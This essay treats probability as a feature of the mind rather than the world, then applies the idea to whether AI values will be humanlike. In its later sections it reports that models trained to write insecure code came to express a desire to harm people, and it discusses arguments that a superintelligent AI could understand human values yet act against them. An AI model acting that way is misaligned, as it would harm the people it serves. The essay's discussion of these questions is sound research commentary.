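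Now take three directions, a, b and c, with b at 60 degrees from each of the others and a and c at 120 degrees. Suppose a pair would give up along a for the first particle and up along c for the second. The first particle must then have "down" as its answer for c. Its answer for b is either down, in which case the pair would also give up-up along a and b, or up, in which case it would give up-up along b and c. So if the answers exist in advance,

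P(up-up along a and c) ≤ P(up-up along a and b) + P(up-up along b and c)

Quantum mechanics gives each of these as ½ sin²(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the directions. The left side is then 3/8 and the right side is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, which breaks the rule. Alain Aspect's experiments in the 1980s supported quantum mechanics, as have later ones.

Jaynes replied in his Cambridge talk that Bell had confused inference with physical influence. If an urn holds one red ball and one white one, someone who learns that the second draw was red knows that the first was white, though the second draw didn't affect the first. Jaynes argued that measuring one particle likewise changes what the experimenter can infer about the other without affecting it. He also suggested that Bell had left out theories in which the hidden properties vary over time.

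The urn shows how distant results can match without any signal between them. But it can't explain why quantum results break Bell's rule, because its balls have their colours in advance, so draws from it always obey the rule. Letting the answers vary over time doesn't help if each particle still has a full set when the experimenters measure it. Jaynes knew that the matter wasn't settled. At the same workshop, Steve Gull presented an argument that two computers running independently could not reproduce the quantum results, and Jaynes asked for a year to look for a hidden assumption in it. He urged physicists to "maintain your faith that there is a rational explanation". That is sensible advice for a researcher, but it isn't evidence that every event has a cause.

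Some deterministic theories are consistent with Bell's theorem, so the theorem doesn't prove that chance is real. David Bohm developed one in which distant particles affect each other instantly. Yudkowsky prefers the many-worlds interpretation, which he defended in a series of posts between April and June 2008. On this view, every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the world, and the laws contain no chance. An experimenter is uncertain only about which branch they will find themselves in.

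Many-worlds keeps chance out of the laws, but it doesn't reduce quantum probabilities to ordinary ignorance. Suppose the theory gives one result a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1. An experimenter who knows the complete state beforehand, and knows that both results will happen, should still expect the first with probability 0.9. This probability comes from the physics. If it came from ignorance about two branches, the principle of indifference would suggest 0.5. Defenders of many-worlds therefore need a further argument that the weights should guide expectations, and philosophers still dispute the existing arguments.

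### De Finetti's theorem

In *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025) use a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti to defend a position close to Yudkowsky's. The theorem concerns exchangeable beliefs, meaning that a person considers a sequence of results equally probable in any order. For example, someone might think heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads, and still learn from the results.

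The biased coin shows how this works. Suppose a person has never thought about bias and simply gives two heads a probability of 0.34, two tails 0.34, and each mixed order 0.16. Their probability for a first head is 0.34 + 0.16, or 0.5. After seeing one, their probability for a second is 0.34/0.5, or 0.68. These are the earlier answers, and this time the calculation doesn't mention a bias. De Finetti proved that this always works. If a person's beliefs are exchangeable for sequences of any length, there is exactly one way to write them as

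P(a sequence with h heads and t tails) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^t μ(dθ)

which is how someone would reason who thought that the coin had a fixed but unknown chance θ of heads and spread their belief over its possible values according to μ. Herrmann and his co-authors conclude that people can keep all the useful mathematics of chance without believing that chances exist.

The theorem shows that people can do without chances in such cases, but it doesn't show that chances don't exist. Readers of *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* made this objection, and Herrmann agreed that the theorem "doesn't rule out chances" and that quantum mechanics gives some evidence for them.

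People usually have exchangeable beliefs about coin tosses because they think the physical set-up stays the same from toss to toss, and they can be wrong about that. The people in the coin study produced less same-side bias as they practised, so anyone who treated their early and late tosses as interchangeable would have missed a real change. Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, doubts that a perfectly rational person's beliefs would be exchangeable at all. After a long run of head, tail, head, tail, most people would expect a head next, but they would have no reason to if the same results had come in a jumbled order.

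Schwarz nevertheless takes de Finetti's side, because belief in fundamental chances also has a problem. Any chance between 0 and 1 is compatible with any series of results, so it is unclear why the results should count as evidence about the chance. Lewis's principle states the connection without explaining it. Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, offer an explanation by deriving the principle from exchangeable beliefs together with laws that require the world's history to be random in a precise mathematical sense.

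Schwarz also suggests why chances seem real. Fifty coin tosses have over a quadrillion possible sequences, too many for a brain to store a probability for each. It could instead store two numbers that describe a spread of belief over a single unknown chance, and update them after every toss. People would then experience the chance as a feature of the coin, much as Yudkowsky's artist supposedly experienced attractiveness as a feature of the woman. This too is a conjecture. Even if it is right, it wouldn't show that atoms have no chances, because a brain could use the same shortcut to track something real.

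### Does anything go?

If probabilities are in the mind, it may seem that people can choose whatever probabilities they like. De Finetti came close to accepting this. Costa (2026) explains in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"* that de Finetti's slogan denied only that probability is an objective property of the world. But de Finetti required only that a person's probabilities be consistent and change properly with evidence, so someone could consistently start out nearly certain of something absurd.

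Yudkowsky replied to this charge in July 2008 in *Probability is Subjectively Objective*. If a lottery sells a hundred million tickets, a buyer who decides to believe that their ticket has a 90 per cent chance of winning won't win any more often. Yudkowsky compares the buyer's reasoning to a calculator adding 2 and 3. The sum takes place inside the calculator, but it is about numbers, and a fault that made the screen show 6 wouldn't change the answer. Similarly, a person works out the probability in their head, but they are thinking about lottery balls, which wishing doesn't affect.

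He gives a second example to rule out appeals to the long run. In 2008 he believed that nobody knew the ten trillionth decimal digit of pi. A person offered $1,000 against $1 that it was not a 4 should have accepted, because nine of the ten possible digits would win. That probability could not be an objective chance, since the digit follows from the definition of pi and could not have been different. This example supports Yudkowsky better than any of the coin examples, because it shows that at least some useful probabilities exist only relative to what a person knows. Lewis, who believed in both credence and chance, could have accepted it too.

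The reply explains why a person can't change a probability at will, but it does less to show that one starting point is better than another. Yudkowsky admits that someone born believing their ticket had a 90 per cent chance of winning would find that figure as obvious as he finds one in a hundred million, and would be just as consistent. He would say "Good luck with that" and expect them to lose. He says there is no neutral standard, because people can judge other starting points only from their own. Jaynes wanted more than this, but the cube factory shows how hard it can be to find a single correct starting point.

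Experience settles many of these disagreements, because people who start with different beliefs tend to converge as they see the same evidence. Most believers in lucky tickets would give up the belief after enough losing draws. But someone with strange enough initial beliefs could treat every loss as a sign that a win was due, and Yudkowsky accepts that no argument from outside those beliefs is certain to persuade them.

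## What do the posts contribute to arguments about AI minds?

Yudkowsky used the mind projection fallacy in an argument about AI before he presented it as a general lesson in clear thinking. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a chapter he wrote for a book on global catastrophes, already contains the bug-eyed monster, the torn dress and the credit to Jaynes, in nearly the same words as the posts. The draft is dated 31 August 2006, about 18 months before the posts. He used the example there to explain why people are so bad at predicting what an AI would do.

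### The 2006 argument

Yudkowsky starts by explaining why people are so alike. He imagines an adaptation that works only in an animal with ten particular genes. If half the population has each gene, independently of the others, the share of animals with all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Natural selection can hardly favour something that so rarely works, so complex adaptations have to build on genes that nearly every member of the species already has. He thinks this is why people everywhere have the same basic emotions and show them with the same facial expressions, though some psychologists dispute that the expressions are universal.

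The only powerful intelligences our ancestors met were other people, so they could evolve to predict one another with little effort by imagining themselves in the other's place. This works because the two brains are similar. It fails for anything without a similar brain, as biologists discovered when they tried to predict evolution by asking what they would do in its place.

The psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil showed in 1996 that the habit persists even when it contradicts people's stated beliefs. Their subjects firmly believed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold stories in which God saves people from drowning, or answered questions about them, they described God as going to one place at a time and doing one thing after another. Another group read the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors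 covered every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake less strongly. This is better evidence than a magazine cover, because the subjects had said what they believed. But it concerns how people picture a story, and a researcher forecasting an AI's behaviour may do better.

Yudkowsky then asks the reader to imagine a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny circle inside a slightly larger one for all biological life, and all other possible minds fill the rest of the map. He says two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

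Yudkowsky also expects people to defend a humanlike prediction after someone points out the mistake. When told that a giant male bug would surely prefer giant female bugs, the illustrator replies that advanced aliens will notice that soft skin is nicer and redesign themselves to like it. He calls this a "fallacy-at-one-remove". An alien that likes hard shells would judge the redesign by its current tastes, which give it no reason to change them.

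This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone would lead an AI to human values. But it assumes that the alien already has settled tastes and decides for itself whether to change them. Developers change a model's dispositions during training without its agreement, so the argument doesn't show that they couldn't give an AI the values they want. Yudkowsky concluded in 2006 that ignorance of how to build a friendly AI need not be deadly if people know they are ignorant. He thought the danger was in feeling sure that an AI would be friendly without understanding why it would be.

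### Fred and Bloogah

Yudkowsky returned to the alien on 27 June 2008 in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, where the artist, now named Fred, defends himself. Fred says that of course the monster will prefer women to its own kind, because it can see that women have soft skin instead of slimy scales, and an intelligent alien wouldn't get something so basic wrong.

Yudkowsky's diagnosis is that Fred has lost an input. Attractiveness depends on who is admiring as well as on whom they admire, so it is a two-place function, which takes two inputs and here returns a number from zero upwards:

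Sexiness: Admirer, Entity → [0, ∞)

Fred treats it as a one-place function:

Sexiness: Entity → [0, ∞)

He might as well ask whether a building is on the left side of the road without saying which way the traveller is going.

Yudkowsky gives a second description that he considers just as correct. Each admirer can have their own one-place function. Fred uses one called Sexiness_20934, a rule about curves, skin, clothing and so on that doesn't mention Fred. The monster, Bloogah, uses Sexiness_72546. Then

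Sexiness_20934(woman) = 5

Sexiness_72546(woman) = 0.01

Sexiness_72546(slime mould) = 3

Bloogah rates a slime mould 300 times as highly as the woman. Fred's rating of 5 for her and Bloogah's 0.01 come from different rules with no common unit, so they don't mean that Fred likes her 500 times as much as Bloogah does.

The programming technique called currying connects the two descriptions. A curried function takes its inputs one at a time. Given the number 2, a curried "plus" returns a new function that adds 2 to its input, so plus(2)(3) is 5. Similarly, Sexiness(Fred) returns the function Sexiness_20934, which returns 5 for the woman.

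Yudkowsky thinks the same distinction clears up the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth puzzle. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. The puzzle is whether "water" means the same thing on both planets. If the concept takes a world as input and returns whatever the clear liquid is, then both planets share the concept but get different answers. If "water" means the answer for our Earth, H₂O, then Twin Earth has no water. Philosophers of language had drawn a similar distinction long before 2008, without the programming terms, and they kept arguing about meaning.

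The analysis rules out two common views of value judgements. One treats the woman's attractiveness as a property of hers, like her height, which leaves out the admirer. The other calls it mere opinion, in the sense that there is nothing to get right. Once people specify which function they mean, she scores 5 on Fred's whatever anyone thinks, and Bloogah could work this out as well as Fred could. But the analysis gives no reason to use one function rather than another. It also doesn't refute a philosopher who believes in objective moral truths and would say that goodness is a one-place property, like mass.

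The same analysis applies to an AI. It might learn exactly what people value, predict all their judgements correctly, and still choose its actions by a different function. Greater intelligence would help it calculate both functions more accurately, but wouldn't change which one it acts on.

Yudkowsky wrote the post about Fred as part of a series on minds in general. Two days earlier, in "The Design Space of Minds-in-General", he had considered every mind that a trillion bits could specify, and argued that any claim that they all share some trait has about two to the power of a trillion chances to be false. In "No Universally Compelling Arguments", posted on 26 June, he claimed that for any argument there is some possible mind that it would not persuade. He originally ended the post about Fred by saying that he would need it later to deal with the words "objective", "subjective" and "arbitrary",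 and he turned to morality that July.

### Three mistakes that are easy to confuse

The magazine cover can illustrate the mind projection fallacy or anthropomorphism. Both are easy to confuse with the typical mind fallacy, the mistake of assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. The blogger Scott Alexander (2009) describes it in *Generalizing From One Example*, using a term he learned from his old professor David Berman. In the late 19th century, people argued over whether anyone literally sees pictures in their mind or whether the phrase is a figure of speech. Francis Galton surveyed people and found that both sides had described themselves correctly but were wrong to assume that everyone else was like them. About 3 per cent could form no mental images at all, while about 5 per cent had images as vivid as sight.

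Alexander also recalls a housemate whose noise kept him from sleeping or studying and who told him he was oversensitive. The example shows how the three mistakes differ. Alexander would have committed the mind projection fallacy if he had thought the noise was unbearable in itself, regardless of who heard it. The housemate committed the typical mind fallacy by assuming that other people's minds deal with noise as hers did. Expecting the noise to annoy a machine, such as a dishwasher, would be anthropomorphism.

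The mistakes also need different remedies. A person can correct mind projection by remembering that a noise is unbearable only to someone who hears it. A person who assumes that others are like them needs facts about other people, such as those from Galton's surveys, and a person who anthropomorphises needs facts about the machine or the alien.

Yudkowsky has given two accounts of what the magazine artists got wrong. In the 2008 posts, the artist never considers the alien's mind, which makes the cover a pure case of mind projection. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, guess instead that the artists imagined being the alien and finding the woman attractive, which is anthropomorphism. A reminder to consider the alien's mind would correct the first mistake, but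 correcting the second requires learning how that mind differs from a person's. The 2006 chapter is compatible with both accounts, because Yudkowsky wrote there that people can predict another mind without realising it. He has no direct evidence for either account, and an artist who just wanted to please human buyers made neither mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against "mechanomorphism", which is expecting an AI to behave like a stereotype of a machine. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, apparently because he thought chess required intuition and imagination. In 1996 the IBM computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and the following year it won their rematch. Deep Blue needed no inspiration to find the sacrifice, because it chose its moves by searching through enormous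 numbers of positions.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject both kinds of reasoning even when they support their own conclusion that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. They dismiss the idea that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, because nobody has shown that an AI would have the human emotions behind revenge. They also dismiss the idea that an AI would destroy humanity without realising that people object. They worry instead that a superintelligent AI would know what people want and not care.

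### Does it follow that AI values will be alien?

Yudkowsky's argument implies that kindness seeming good to someone is no reason for them to expect every intelligent being to value it. The expectation could still be correct, since people sometimes hold true beliefs for bad reasons. They should judge whether a particular AI values kindness by whatever other evidence there is, which might point either way.

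The wide range of possible minds is a good argument against claims about all of them, because one exception refutes such a claim. But it doesn't show that the next AI will probably have alien values. That depends on which designs developers are likely to build, and they don't choose at random. Treating every design as equally likely would also raise the cube factory problem, where the answer depended on whether one counted lengths, areas or volumes.

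Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes a similar objection in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Pope expects real AI systems to occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, near humans, partly because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. In 2006 Yudkowsky could not have known that developers would build AI this way.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how learning from text might make an AI humanlike. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. To predict what people write, a language model has to represent what the people and characters in a text believe and want, so it learns to imitate many of them. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to.

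Their evidence includes the finding that models trained to insert security flaws into the code users request also start to express a desire to harm people. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. On the persona account, the model is learning what sort of character would write such code. That character is probably malicious unless the user asked for the flaws, in which case it is only following instructions.

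Marks and colleagues therefore recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about the Assistant. They give a reason for expecting this particular system to resemble a person, so they avoid the artist's mistake, even though their advice seems to be what Yudkowsky ruled out in 2006. The advice applies only to the Assistant character, not the underlying model. They are also unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the character explains, and whether the model might have aims of its own.

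### How human are the values of today's models?

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) queried each of 106 language models 150,000 times, using 625 scenarios. They compared the models' answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey on ten scales from a standard psychological theory of values, including power, tradition and benevolence. The models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most were further from the country they most resembled than any two national populations were from each other (at most 0.484).

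The measure of distance combines two things:

distance² = (gap between the averages)² + a term for the difference in spread

The gap between the averages accounted for about 92 per cent of the squared distance. The models' answers were also unusually uniform, and for 11 of 21 representative models they varied less than people's answers did in any country.

These models don't express the values of any human population, but the study can't show that their values are alien. Its ten scales describe human values, and any set of answers will be scored as some mixture of them, so a value that no human holds would have been almost impossible to detect. The study also measured the models' answers, which may differ from their behavior.

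It isn't clear that models have stable values. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of outcomes and concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Ajayi (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, systematically varied the details of such choices and found significant incoherence even in the most capable models tested. Ajayi saw no sign that greater capability removes this incoherence, though models with time to reason were somewhat more coherent.

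Evidence that a model understands human values is easier to find. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), researchers told models to hold particular values, and the models' questionnaire answers reproduced the way values tend to occur together in people. The result shows only that a model can calculate the human function, as Bloogah could calculate Fred's.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection about human text on another page of their supplement, *If AIs are trained on human data*, with "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They explain why more fully in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. An AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same best day for ever. Another might devote a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", and grant wishes until somebody wished for the end of humanity. They offer these examples to illustrate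 how narrow the target is, not as predictions.

Yudkowsky adds that an AI's good behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do with far more power. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) give the same answers for 1, 2 and 3, but for 4 they give 4 and 10. Similarly, an AI's values could match ours in every case its developers have tested and differ in one they haven't.

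This argument no longer depends on the mind projection fallacy. The question is now how close to ours an AI's values need to be, given that some of them may be humanlike. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the answer depends on what the AI is for. Small differences could be disastrous if it pursues long-term goals with unlimited power, but its motives can be quite strange if it follows instructions and reliably refuses to seize power. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, and people still find them reliable enough to use.

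Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, also points out that AIs learn concepts such as honesty early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Evolution couldn't make humans care about genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it. He notes that good behaviour in current models carries over fairly well to new situations, which suggests that training doesn't select at random among the functions that fit. The main dispute is whether this will continue in much more capable systems, and Carlsmith himself thinks relying on it in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

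### Are AI safety researchers anthropomorphising?

The engineer Eric Drexler turns the charge of anthropomorphism against AI safety, the field that Yudkowsky helped to found. When a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked what mistakes people had made in building up the field, Drexler answered that it had adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism", by which he means the unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solving system will resemble an animal. Animals are single actors whose ancestors had to survive to reproduce, but AI systems don't have to be like that. He adds that even the abstract "rational agent" of AI theory began as an idealised model of a human being.

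Drexler's last point is weaker than it seems, because a model that economists or philosophers devised for people may still describe something else. For example, it is useful to say that Deep Blue acts as though it wants to win, although it has no feelings about chess. His main point is stronger, because Yudkowsky's map of possible minds includes systems that solve problems without pursuing any lasting goal of their own. The argument against expecting a humanlike AI is therefore also an argument against expecting a single agent with ambitions.

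According to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler accepts that people could build such agents but denies that transforming the world with AI requires them. Developers may build them anyway. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.
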